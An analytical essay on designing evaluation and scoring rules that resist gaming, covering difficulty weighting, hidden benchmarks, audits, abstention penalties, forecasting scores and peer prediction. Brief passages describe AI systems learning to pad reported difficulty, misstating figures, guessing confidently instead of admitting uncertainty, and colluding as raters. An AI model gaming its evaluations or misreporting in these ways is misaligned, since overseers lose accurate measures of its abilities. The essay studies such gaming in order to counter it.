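Evaluators rarely know how much effort padding takes each agent. To choose a good weight in the linear model, they need only a rough estimate of how much that effort varies between agents. When 1/c has a standard deviation of 1, any weight from 0.5 to 0.7 gives an error of at most 0.33, compared with the minimum of 0.29 at a weight of 0.59. But if the standard deviation were 3, the best weight would be a third, and a weight of 0.59 would give an error of 1.26, worse than ignoring difficulty altogether.

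An evaluator can learn how hard padding is for an agent by changing the weight. If the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6, an agent whose tasks haven't changed will raise its reported difficulty by 0.1/c. Frankel and Kartik mention a field experiment in which Bjorkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested a method for estimating responses to such rules. But an agent that expects the evaluator to use the estimate against it may pad less during the trial.

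Hardt and colleagues tested how well their classification method works when the evaluator misjudges the cost of gaming. They used 7,076 short reviews from the Brazilian site Apontador, half of them spam, and guessed what it would cost a spammer to change each of 15 features. They gave the method a distorted version of these costs, while simulated spammers responded to the undistorted ones with an extra cost added. The method still beat a standard classifier, even when there was only a little gaming. This suggests the method can tolerate some error in the costs, but the simulated spammers always chose their best response, so the test doesn't show how the method copes with real spammers.

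Miller and colleagues' result holds even if agents come only reasonably close to their best response, but people may not manage even that. For example, the people whom Vispoel and colleagues taught to exploit an adaptive test did worse than ordinary reviewers. Some agents may also pad their reports out of habit, whatever the weight. A lower weight still limits how much this padding affects the scores, but it doesn't make the reports more accurate.

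AI systems may fit the theory more closely. Training strengthens whatever earns a reward, so a proposer can learn to pad without knowing how much effort padding takes. A model can also state a false difficulty figure with almost no effort. As c approaches zero, the padding b/c grows without limit for any positive weight, and the best weight falls to zero. The same is true for the programmer who doubles her time estimate, if she has no qualms about lying.

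The linear model also assumes that every agent wants a higher score. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* allows agents to want different results. For example, an AI company might prefer a low figure when it reports how much of its research its own models do.

Agents may also alter records for reasons other than the score. If a hospital's diagnoses affect both its income and its published death rate, it may pad them mainly for the money. Giving the diagnoses less weight in the death rate will then do little to make them more accurate, so the evaluator has no reason to go below the weight given by an ordinary regression. That weight is 0.5 if the padding varies as much as true difficulty and is unrelated to it.

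## Do hidden tasks, random tasks and audits reduce gaming?

Giving reported difficulty less weight reduces padding even when agents know the whole scoring rule. An evaluator can also leave agents unsure which tasks will count, how much each will count, or whether anyone will check their claims.

Random draws work most directly against task selection, because agents who have to do the tasks the evaluator draws can't choose the ones they prefer. But agents can still prepare for the tasks they expect and neglect the rest. To prevent that, the evaluator has to make the tasks hard to predict.

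### Uncertain rewards and balanced effort

In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they didn't know which part the exam would cover. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when this kind of secrecy helps. In one of their examples, *U.S. News* ranked American law schools using published weights, and some schools cut their full-time student numbers to raise the median test score and created jobs for their graduates to improve their employment figures.

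In their model, an employer wants an agent to work on two tasks and prefers a balance between them. One task takes the agent λ times as much effort as the other, and only the agent knows which. If the employer pays the same published rate for both, the agent works only on the easier task, even if the other takes just 1% more effort.

Paying more for the task the agent finds harder would fix this, but the employer doesn't know which task that is. Letting the agent choose between two pay schemes doesn't help, because it can choose the one that pays more for the task it finds easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that when pay rises linearly with results, no menu of published schemes gets both kinds of agent to work on both tasks.

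Now suppose a coin toss decides which task the employer pays for, and the agent has to do the work without knowing the result. An agent that works on only one task has an even chance of earning nothing for it. If it dislikes risk, it will insure itself by working on both. When it does, the difference in effort between the two tasks is

effort gap = log(λ) / (r × pay rate)

where r measures how much the agent dislikes risk. With λ at 1.2 and a pay rate of 1, an agent with an r of 2 puts 61% of its effort into the cheaper task, and one with an r of 4 puts in 55%. If r is below about 0.4, the agent ignores the costlier task altogether.

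An agent that dislikes risk wants higher pay to accept uncertainty. Paying for one result instead of two also makes the agent's income depend more on errors in measuring that result. The employer can reduce the effect of these errors by paying something for each task and using the coin to choose which task earns the higher rate. But the agent then divides its effort less evenly between the tasks, so its pay depends more on the coin and it wants more compensation for that risk.

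Ederer and colleagues find that secrecy is most likely to beat a published scheme when the agent only slightly prefers one task and strongly dislikes risk, and the employer cares a lot about balance. It also helps if measurement errors are small or tend to affect both tasks alike. A published scheme is better if the employer knows which task the agent finds easier, if the agent hardly minds risk, or if balance isn't worth the extra effort.

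The case for secrecy also depends on keeping the pay scheme simple. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a published but more complicated scheme could achieve the same result for less money. They prefer the coin toss because people find complicated schemes hard to understand. They cite an experiment by Abeler and Jäger in which people facing complex incentives chose effort levels further from the best-paying ones.

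Random weights are less useful against padding. In the linear model of padding, an agent that cares only about its average score pads according to the average weight on reported difficulty. If the evaluator replaces a fixed weight of 0.59 with a coin toss between 0 and 1.18, this agent pads just as much, and the scores get noisier.

### A test the developer can't see

AI companies know their benchmarks well, and many benchmarks leave out things that users need. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society and a developer who may know others. The developer chooses how to train its model to get the highest score it can.

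Suppose coding, mathematics and translation matter equally, and a model's score on each is the square root of the share of training spent on it. If the evaluator publishes a test of coding and mathematics, the developer splits its training evenly between those two. Its model scores 0.71 on each and 0 on translation, an average of 0.47 across all three. If the developer instead thinks the test is equally likely to cover any of the three, it trains equally on all three and the average rises to 0.58.

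Truong and colleagues prove that no published, fixed set of tasks can guarantee the best result for society if it leaves some tasks out. Their result concerns the worst case, since for any such set they can construct a missing task that matters enough to make the developer's choice a bad one. A real benchmark with gaps may still do well if practice on its tasks also improves the skills it leaves out.

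Their remedy is for the evaluator to keep its list private and score the model on one task drawn from it at random. The developer's best response is then to train for the tasks it believes may be on the list, in proportion to how likely it thinks they are. If those beliefs match what matters to society, the result is ideal, even if the evaluator has never heard of some of the tasks. Otherwise, society's loss is at most

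4B × distance between the developer's beliefs and social importance

Here B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

The bound is loose. Suppose the developer in the example thinks coding has a 50% chance of coming up, mathematics 30% and translation 20%. The distance from equal weights is 0.17 and B is 1, so the bound allows a loss of 0.67, but the average score falls only from 0.58 to 0.54.

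This developer trains more broadly because it believes the hidden list may be longer than it is, not because the evaluator draws a task at random. It cares only about its expected score, so it would train the same way if the evaluator scored it on every task on the hidden list. If the evaluator published the list and then drew one task from it, the developer would train only for the tasks on the list. The developer may also stop believing that the list is longer after many rounds of testing.

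### How fast the secret leaks

Scoring a model on a single task reveals little about the evaluator's task list, but the score is very noisy. If a model's results vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3, a score based on one task has a standard error of 0.3. Using 50 tasks drawn from a list of 1,000 reduces the standard error to about 0.04. However, if the developer sees the tasks afterwards, as Truong and colleagues assume, it gets 50 examples of what the evaluator tests.

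They bound the loss from this learning for a developer who starts with exactly the right beliefs. After it has seen m tasks out of a total of F that matter, the loss is at most

4Bm / (m + F)

With 1,000 tasks and 50 revealed in each round, the bound is 0.19B after the first round and 0.52B after the third. The loss can never exceed B, because no task's score can fall by more than B, so the bound is uninformative once m passes F/3, which happens in round 7.

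A tighter argument replaces the 4 with a 2, because the best model and the developer's model differ by at most B on every task. The tighter bound stays informative until round 20. However, both bounds assume that the developer gives its initial beliefs as much weight as F observed tasks. If it gave them the weight of only 100 tasks, F in the formula would become 100, and the original bound would exceed B in the first round.

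The actual loss can be small even when its upper bound is useless. Truong and colleagues tested their model with data from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. They used 48 AI systems' answers to 13,542 questions to estimate how much each question draws on eight underlying skills. They then simulated a developer with a fixed training budget and 400 tasks. The evaluator knew 90 of the tasks, and those 90 needed only four of the eight skills.

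Publishing more of the 90 tasks didn't help, because the developer still had no reason to train the other four skills. When the list was hidden, the benefit grew with the number of skills the developer knew about. A developer that knew all eight and could practise on enough tasks came close to the best result for society.

In the repeated version, the loss grew over time, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. The losses in one chart stayed below about 0.006, on a scale where no score can exceed 1. With 32 tasks revealed per round, the theoretical bound would have stopped being informative in round 5. A second chart shows total losses over 200 rounds, with up to 64 tasks revealed per round. Some of these totals are near 8, or about 0.04 per round, so losses in some settings were probably larger than those in the first chart, though still far below the bound.

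The questions came from a real benchmark, but the developers were simulated to behave as the theory assumes, so the experiment can't show what a real company would believe about a hidden test or how many of its engineers' guesses would be right.

Truong and colleagues suggest that evaluators keep changing what they test, using user complaints and coverage reviews to find gaps. In the simulations with such corrections, the loss rose at first and then fell, and faster correction allowed the evaluator to reveal more. Their formula for the best number of tasks per round recommended about 10 with slow correction and 12 with faster correction, but the best numbers in the simulations were 3 and 34. The formula is a rough guide at best, although its recommendation for faster correction did almost as well as the best number, as did a wide range of others.

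Correction may be too slow in practice. According to Truong and colleagues, HELM, a well-known collection of AI benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

A developer can also prepare for hidden tasks without seeing them. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that training tasks may closely resemble those in a hidden test. A high score then shows that the model is good at that type of task, but may show little about how well it handles messier work.

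Hiding tasks can make a benchmark less informative. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI companies and 51 groups of customers. They compared each benchmark's scores with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it matched best. Making the benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on most of them but widened it on a few, depending on which skills gained weight in the hidden version. The researchers chose the customers' needs and the scoring, and offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast.

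### When secrecy backfires

Research on strategic classification is less favourable to secrecy. If an evaluator raises a cutoff to allow for padding, the adjustment works only if agents respond as expected, and agents who don't know the cutoff may not.

The professional body, for example, wants to give a badge to engineers whose projects have a true difficulty above 3. Engineers can add up to 2 points through paperwork, so the body sets the cutoff at 5. If it keeps the cutoff secret and all the engineers believe the cutoff is 4.9, those with projects between 3 and 4.9 will pad their records to 4.9 and fail. Those with projects between 4.9 and 5 won't pad their records, and will fail too. An error of 0.1 in the engineers' guess therefore denies the badge to every deserving engineer whose project is between 3 and 5.

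Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the extra error from secrecy the "price of opacity". They show that a small difference between the real rule and people's estimate of it can affect many more people, because everyone who pads aims for the estimated cutoff. In their experiments with synthetic data and loan applications, the extra error could be large.

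Secrecy can also make a rule that ignores gaming more accurate, at least until people improve their guesses. If the professional body had set the cutoff at 3, without allowing for padding, and engineers guessed 2.9, everyone who padded would fail and everyone who deserved the badge would get it. People can improve their guesses by pooling information. In Germany, volunteers collected people's credit data to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, a secret credit score.

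Applicants may also judge this year's rule by earlier ones, as students do when universities publish past cutoffs. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study an evaluator who keeps learning and changing the rule while agents respond to a weighted average of past rules. If each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it, the worst-case number of mistakes can rise by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ), which is ten when γ is 0.9. In other cases, the factor is the number of different true records that agents can make look the same.

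These are worst cases for evaluators who don't use randomness, and they arise because the evaluator has to change the rule. An evaluator who already knew a perfect rule could use it every time and make no mistakes, even if agents knew only past rules.

Ahmadi and colleagues proved in 2023 that an evaluator who picks a rule at random should announce the result before agents respond. If the evaluator keeps the result secret, its excess mistakes over the best fixed rule may grow in proportion to the number of agents, whereas if it announces the result, they can grow more slowly, so that the average excess per agent shrinks towards zero. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) builds on this proof. It shows that when a perfect rule exists, randomness can reduce mistakes in a short series of decisions, but over a long enough series it can't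 improve on the known worst-case limit for evaluators who don't use it.

These results are consistent with Bentham. A student who doesn't know the questions studies more of the syllabus, which is what the examiner wants, whereas hiding the cutoff from an engineer only changes how much paperwork they do and leaves the evaluator unsure how much to discount it. Keeping tasks secret is therefore more promising than keeping the credit for difficulty secret.

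An evaluator can also reveal part of the rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) considers an evaluator who can narrow down the possible rules but must not exclude the true one. For example, the professional body could announce that the cutoff is between 4.5 and 5. Engineers who wanted to be safe would then aim for 5.

### The arithmetic of random audits

Audits can work even if everyone knows the rule, because agents don't need to be unsure about anything except which claims the auditor will check. Suppose that exaggerating a task's difficulty gains an agent g, and an auditor catches the exaggeration with probability p. If caught, the agent loses the gain and pays a penalty. Exaggeration doesn't pay on average if

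penalty ≥ g(1 − p) / p

The probability p is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the auditor recognises a false claim. If an evaluator audits a fifth of all claims and spots half of the false ones it audits, p is 0.1. The penalty then has to be at least 9g, or at least 10g if the agent keeps its gain even when caught.

If an audit only takes back the gain from a false claim, an agent with any chance of escaping detection can still expect to gain by exaggerating. Medicare's early audits had this weakness. If the largest penalty the evaluator can impose beyond taking back the gain is equal to the gain, it has to catch at least half of all false claims to deter exaggeration.

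Agents often make many claims, which makes them easier to deter. Suppose an agent reports 100 tasks, and an auditor checks ten at random and always recognises a false claim. If one claim is false, the auditor has a 10% chance of finding it. If 20 are false, the chance of finding at least one is about 90%. Suppose also that after a single discovery, the agent loses all its gains plus nine times the gain from one false claim. The agent then can't gain on average, however many false claims it makes.

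Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose the evaluator that audits a fifth of claims wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones it checks. An honest claim then has a 1% chance of drawing a penalty. Because honest agents now risk a penalty too, the penalty needed to deter exaggeration rises to 10g, and an honest agent loses an average of 0.1g per claim. Checking every rejected claim a second time would reduce this loss, and would take little work because few claims are rejected.

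The evaluator can audit claims of high difficulty more often, as long as every claim that could gain from exaggeration has some chance of an audit. If agents learn that the auditor ignores claims below a difficulty of 3, they can safely exaggerate up to 2.9.

Audits also work only on claims that an evaluator can check. An evaluator who doubts that a software task takes eight hours can time a few professionals on it, but has no similar way to check a programmer's private expectations. And auditing claims doesn't stop agents who describe their tasks truthfully from choosing the ones that suit them.

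When audits work, they make padding less worthwhile, so the evaluator can give reported difficulty more weight. That reduces the penalty on agents who take hard tasks and describe them honestly.

### Fairness and the right to know the rule

Secrecy affects some people more than others. In the loan experiments by Ghalme and colleagues, people estimated the lender's rule from what happened to others they knew, and those with few social connections could suffer disproportionately. A secret difficulty correction could likewise favour a large hospital chain over a single rural hospital, because the chain can compare scores across its sites.

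People also need to know the rule behind a decision to challenge it. A surgeon with a poor rating can't check whether the formula left out a patient's kidney disease unless she knows that kidney disease counts. If the evaluator hides the formula to prevent padding, it also hides its own mistakes. Truong and colleagues accept that private benchmarks can make evaluators harder to audit and less accountable to the public. This matters more when an evaluator has a conflict of interest, such as selling services to the companies it rates.

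*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) distinguishes publishing a test's items, which can speed up gaming, from publishing its procedures, which can improve accountability without exposing the items. An evaluator could publish how it chooses and marks tasks, how it corrects for difficulty, how often it audits and what the penalties are. An independent reviewer could see the hidden tasks and handle appeals.

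Even when random selection gives every agent the same chances, two equally able agents may draw tasks that suit one and not the other. A difficulty rating that is right on average won't correct for that. Giving every agent the same hidden tasks avoids differences in the draw, but the tasks may still suit some agents better than others. Giving each agent more tasks reduces both problems but reveals more of the hidden task list.

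An evaluator can publish retired tasks so that agents can check its marking. But developers can also learn from those tasks what later ones may look like. An evaluator that added new kinds of task as slowly as HELM did would soon have few kinds that developers hadn't seen.

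## Can scores be designed so that picking or skipping tasks does not pay?

Assigning tasks at random stops agents from choosing them, but an evaluator often can't make agents do the tasks they are assigned. A forecaster may not have time for a question, and an AI model may be unable to answer one. The evaluator then has to decide how to score a skipped task.

Suppose an agent is offered ten tasks and knows which four it has a 90% chance of completing and which six it has a 30% chance of completing. If it attempts all ten, it scores 0.54 on average. Which tasks it should attempt depends on the scoring rule.

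| A skipped task counts as | The agent's best choice | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it drops out of the average) | Attempt only tasks from the first four | 0.90 |
| A failure | Attempt all ten | 0.54 |
| Half a success | Attempt four and skip six | 0.66 |

Leaving skipped tasks out of the score gives an agent the most reward for picking its tasks. Counting them as failures removes that reward, but the agent then attempts tasks it will probably get wrong, which does harm if anyone relies on the answers. Giving half credit for each skipped task discourages bad guesses, but an agent that skips everything scores 0.5.

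The evaluator could instead give each skipped task the average agent's success rate, so that nobody gains by avoiding tasks that everyone finds hard. An agent can still gain by skipping tasks that it finds harder than the average agent does. For example, if the average agent succeeds at 50% of the tasks in each half of a test, and another agent succeeds at 70% in one half and 30% in the other, the two are equally good overall, but the second can score 60% by skipping its worse half.

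### When to say "I don't know"

If the evaluator wants answers only from agents that are fairly sure, it can set the penalty for mistakes to match. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t). An agent whose chance of being right is p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points. An agent that is 80% sure should answer, because it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, but one that is 60% sure should not, because it expects to lose 0.6 points.

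The evaluator has to add up the points over all the tasks offered. Suppose an agent is 99% sure of one answer and 80% sure of another. Its expected total is 1.16 if it answers both and 0.96 if it answers only the first. But if the evaluator averages over only the questions attempted, the agent can raise its expected score from 0.58 to 0.96 by skipping the second.

Extra credit for hard tasks also lowers the confidence threshold for answering. If a right answer to a hard question earns 2 points and a mistake still loses 3, answering raises the expected score at any confidence above 60%, so agents will guess more on the hard questions. To keep the threshold at 75%, the evaluator has to double the penalty to 6 points.

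Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose this penalty for AI benchmarks. (They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) They argue that language models keep confidently stating falsehoods partly because most benchmarks count "I don't know" as a failure, so a model that guesses when unsure outscores an otherwise identical model that admits it doesn't know. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its marking guide such an answer could still score below one containing some falsehoods.

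Several exams have used penalties for wrong answers, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues would also state the confidence threshold for answering in each question's instructions. If developers don't know the threshold, a cautious model may score best under one penalty and a bold one under another. When the instructions state it, a single model can adapt to every threshold and score best at all of them.

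They also want the penalties added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. A separate test of honesty would do little to discourage guessing if a dozen better-known tests still rewarded it.

A better penalty wouldn't eliminate false answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists other explanations for them, including a proof that no language model can be right about every input, and training on the preferences of human raters, who like answers that agree with them. Thresholds also work only if the model can estimate reasonably well how likely it is to be right. There is some evidence that large models can, at least for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

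### Double or nothing

Crowd workers do small online jobs such as labelling pictures, often for a fixed sum per job, so they have little reason to admit that they aren't sure. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a payment rule for workers who may skip questions. The employer hides a few questions with known answers among the rest and bases the pay on those.

With three hidden check questions, a threshold of 50% and a top payment of 80 cents, the reward starts at 10 cents. It doubles for each check question the worker gets right and stays the same for each one she skips. A single wrong answer reduces it to zero. Answering with confidence p multiplies her expected pay by 2p, and skipping leaves it unchanged, so she should answer whenever she is more than 50% sure. For any other threshold T, a right answer multiplies the reward by 1/T.

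Shah and Zhou prove that taking away everything for one mistake, harsh as it seems, is the only rule that gives workers the right incentive to skip and also meets a much milder condition. Under that condition, which they call "no free lunch", a worker who gets every check question she attempts wrong receives the minimum payment.

The main step is short. A worker whose confidence is exactly T must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so

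T × pay if right + (1 − T) × pay if wrong = pay if skipped

Suppose there are two check questions and the minimum payment is zero. Under the condition, a worker who gets the first wrong and skips the second is paid nothing, so the right-hand side is zero. Since payments can't be negative, both payments on the left must also be zero, including the one for getting the second question right. One mistake therefore reduces her pay to zero, and the same argument works for any number of questions.

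An employer could instead pay for each check question separately, giving a third of the 80 cents for a right answer and half that for a skip. This also gives workers the right incentive to skip, but someone who answers yes-or-no questions at random earns 40 cents on average. Under the doubling rule, that person earns an average of 10 cents, or less than a tenth of a cent if there are ten check questions.

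In preliminary experiments on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, with over 900 worker-task pairs, Shah and Zhou found that error rates fell significantly at the same or lower cost.

The rule is better for paying people than for rating them. A worker who is right 95% of the time and answers 20 check questions has only a 36% chance of earning anything, so her pay from one job is poor evidence of her ability. The theory also assumes that she cares only about her average pay. If she has 40 cents and is 60% sure of the last answer, she should answer and risk the 40 cents for 80, but many people would skip the question and keep the 40.

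The rule also doesn't stop a worker from choosing easy jobs, because Shah and Zhou assume that she already has her questions. If she is 95% sure of each check question in one job and 60% sure in another, her expected pay is 69 cents for the first and 17 cents for the second.

### Comparing forecasts on the same question

Skipping is easier to handle in forecasting, because a forecaster who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question can state a probability of 50%. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Someone who honestly states a probability p expects to score p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. If the evaluator counts every skipped question as a forecast of 50%, skipping never improves a forecaster's expected score. If a skipped question scored 0.2 instead, skipping would improve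 the expected score of anyone whose honest forecast lay between 28% and 72%.

This default doesn't correct for difficulty, though. Forecasting sites usually do that by comparing people who answered the same question. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the site's peer score as

peer score = 100 × (your log score − average log score of the others)

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability someone gave to what happened. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning people maximise their expected score by stating what they believe.

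If everyone gives a 95% chance to an event that is 95% likely, everyone's Metaculus peer score is zero, so nobody gains by looking for easy questions. The same forecast would earn about 71 points on average under Metaculus's Baseline score, which compares each forecast with chance. *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores* describes a leaderboard that adds up Baseline points across questions, so it rewards people for answering many questions, including easy ones. Metaculus wanted one score that users could reliably raise with time and effort. That is a reasonable aim for a website that needs forecasts, but it makes the total a poor measure of skill alone.

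Peer scores don't remove the gain from a private advantage. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, point out that someone may know more about the car industry than about finance. Suppose a car analyst rightly gives some events in her industry a 90% chance while everyone else says 50%. She earns an average of

100 × (0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5)) = 37

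points per question. On banking questions the positions are reversed, and she loses an average of 37. If she answers equal numbers of each, her total is about zero. But Metaculus gives 0 for a question that someone doesn't forecast, so she can skip the banking questions and keep all her gains.

The score also depends on who else makes forecasts. If the other forecasters had said 80% instead of 50%, the analyst would have scored less than 4 points per question. She can score ten times as much by finding questions that attract weak forecasters, because peer scores, unlike chess ratings, don't adjust for the opponents' strength.

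Metaculus divides tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each person's total score. It says this encourages people to forecast early and on every question. Squaring makes a large total more valuable, but the analyst still lowers her total by answering questions on which she expects to do worse than other forecasters. Squaring can also reward gambling, because a guaranteed total of 100 is worth 10,000 when squared, while an even chance of 0 or 200 is worth 20,000 on average. Metaculus therefore describes the method as essentially proper only for tournaments with enough independent questions.

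Weak forecasters can also avoid losses by copying Metaculus's combined forecast, which tends to earn a positive peer score because it beats most of the individual forecasts that go into it. Many tournaments therefore hide the combined forecast for a while after a question opens.

### Choosing when to forecast

A forecaster can also influence which days count toward a score. In one Metaculus example, the question is whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve early only if the answer is yes. If the site averaged only the days before the question resolved, people could forecast nearly 100% at first and lower their forecasts later. An early landing would then leave only their best days in the average. Metaculus prevents this by scoring each day after an early resolution as zero.

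Schuler and colleagues found a related fault in a score used by Cultivate Labs, which runs forecasting platforms. The score compares each person with the median forecaster and multiplies the difference by the share of days on which the person had a forecast. Poor forecasters could therefore improve their scores by forecasting on fewer days. For example, someone who gave the true answer a 25% chance on both days of a two-day question scored worse than someone who gave the same forecast on the second day only.

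The paper's own score gives every missed day the largest possible error, so making any forecast is at least as good as making none. But the penalty for missing days can outweigh accuracy. In the paper's example, a person who misses the first day and then gives the right answer a 75% chance scores 0.90, where lower is better. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% on both days would do better, scoring 0.50.

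*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes another common correction, which subtracts the crowd's average Brier score on a question and divides by the spread of the scores. Subtracting is harmless, since one person barely affects a large crowd's average. Dividing can reward exaggeration because the spread depends on whether the event happens. Suppose half the crowd says 85% and half says 95%. Their scores differ nine times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does, so the correction shrinks everyone's result nine times as much. A forecaster who believes the probability is 90% then gets the best expected score by saying 99%.

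Atanasov and Himmelstein also list skipping as a possible sign of skill, for example when someone skips questions that have no correct answer. This adds to Merkle and colleagues' evidence that people's selections are informative. But to reward such skipping, an evaluator has to know which questions a good forecaster should skip.

### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and similar sites, and the other half come from data such as share prices. At first everyone answered the same questions, so plain Brier scores were enough. Once newer models began to answer different ones, the institute introduced a difficulty-adjusted score, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe in *How well can large language models predict the future?*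 It amounts to

adjusted score = (forecast − outcome)² − question difficulty

For market questions on the main leaderboard, a question's difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. The other questions have no market, so the institute estimates their difficulty and the forecasters' skill together, which requires overlap between the sets of questions that forecasters answer. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had no questions in common with the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, so the benchmark compared them through other models.

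The arithmetic for market questions is neat. If a forecaster's probability p is correct and the market price is m, the adjusted score averages

−(p − m)²

A lower score is better, so the forecaster gains only by disagreeing with the market and being right. The score averages zero whether both give a probability of 97% or both give 50%, so choosing near-certain questions no longer helps.

A forecaster can greatly improve her score by answering only questions on which she disagrees with the market. Suppose she has inside knowledge of ten questions out of 100, and rightly says 90% where the market says 50%. She agrees with the market on the other 90. Her adjusted score is −0.016 over all 100 questions and −0.16 over the ten. The superforecasters' score on market questions is −0.017, so if she answered only the ten, she would appear to beat the market by about nine times as much as they do.

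ForecastBench limits how much systems can choose their questions by requiring them to answer at least 95% and entering a forecast of 50% for any that are missing. Dominus (2026) describes these rules in *The Copier Line*, an analysis of 423,396 market forecasts, and finds that the difficulty correction isn't quite neutral. The average forecaster trails the market least on questions where the price is near 50%. This shortfall differs by 0.035 between the most and least certain questions, which is twice the superforecasters' whole margin. The difference probably arises because a forecaster with no idea can answer 50%, which scores no worse than the market when the price is also 50% but 0.23 worse when the price is correctly at 2%. A weak system that could choose its questions would therefore pick the uncertain ones. The superforecasters' mix of questions made almost no difference to their score.

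The prompts on the main leaderboard include a market price from about ten days before the deadline, so a system can also do fairly well by copying that price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. The difficulty correction makes copying easy to recognise, since a system that submitted the price on the deadline would score exactly zero. The older price is slightly less accurate and scores 0.008. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

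The leaderboard now shows a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduce in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

The Forecasting Research Institute said that the index was strictly proper, until a reader pointed out that taking a square root can change the best forecast. On a single question, someone who thinks an event is 60% likely would maximise their expected index by forecasting 100%. The institute acknowledged the error but explained that it doesn't affect the rankings, because the site takes the root only after averaging.

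The index can also move when nobody's forecasts change. To avoid taking the root of a negative number, the site first adds the average difficulty of the market questions to the adjusted score. As the pool of questions got harder, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell 4.7 points in four months, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024 and their adjusted score stayed the same.

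The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that a system from Cassi AI was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute warned that the comparison grows less reliable over time because the human forecasts were already two years old, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

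### When nobody knows the right answer

All these rules need an answer to check against. Often there isn't one, for example when people judge whether pictures are offensive or when students on a large online course mark each other's essays. An evaluator could pay raters for agreeing with each other, but if most pictures are harmless, the raters can agree by calling every picture harmless without looking.

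*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposes paying raters only for agreement beyond what chance would produce. The reward for a picture is 1 if two raters agree and 0 if they don't, minus the probability that they would agree by chance, given how often each rater gives each answer on other pictures. Two raters who always say "harmless" agree every time, but their expected agreement is also 1, so they earn nothing.

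Suppose instead that half the pictures are offensive and that each rater judges 80% of them correctly. They agree on 68% of pictures, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. They would agree on 50% by chance, so each earns the difference, an average of 0.18 per picture. The evaluator can scale this reward up until it is worth the effort of looking. If only a tenth of the pictures are offensive, the average falls to 0.065, so the evaluator has to scale it up further.

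Dasgupta and Ghosh let raters decide separately for each task whether to make an effort. They prove that full effort and honest reports on every task form an equilibrium, meaning that no rater can do better by changing strategy alone. They also prove that no other equilibrium pays raters more. If each task also has some chance, however small, of being checked by a trusted rater, full effort is essentially the only equilibrium.

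The mechanism needs at least two raters on each task and several tasks per rater. The tasks must have two possible answers, and raters who try must do better than guessing. The proof also assumes that a rater who tries is equally accurate on every task, so it doesn't cover cases where raters can see that some tasks are harder. Suppose two raters can judge whether a picture is offensive with 95% accuracy if it is obvious and 55% if it is murky, and half of each kind are offensive. On average, a rater who tries scores 0.405 on an obvious picture and 0.005 on a murky one, so both raters will probably look only at the obvious ones.

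Raters could also collude. If they agree to call every picture with a dark background offensive, and half the pictures have one, they earn 0.5 per picture, well above the 0.18 for honest work. Copies of one AI model might do something similar without planning it, since they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Rewarding effort on a whole set of tasks

An evaluator that can check the answers can design one score for a whole set of tasks so that an agent doesn't gain by neglecting some of them. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) considers an instructor who can't see how hard a student works and has a fixed maximum grade to give. Working on a task takes effort c and reveals the answer with probability p. Otherwise the student learns nothing and can only guess.

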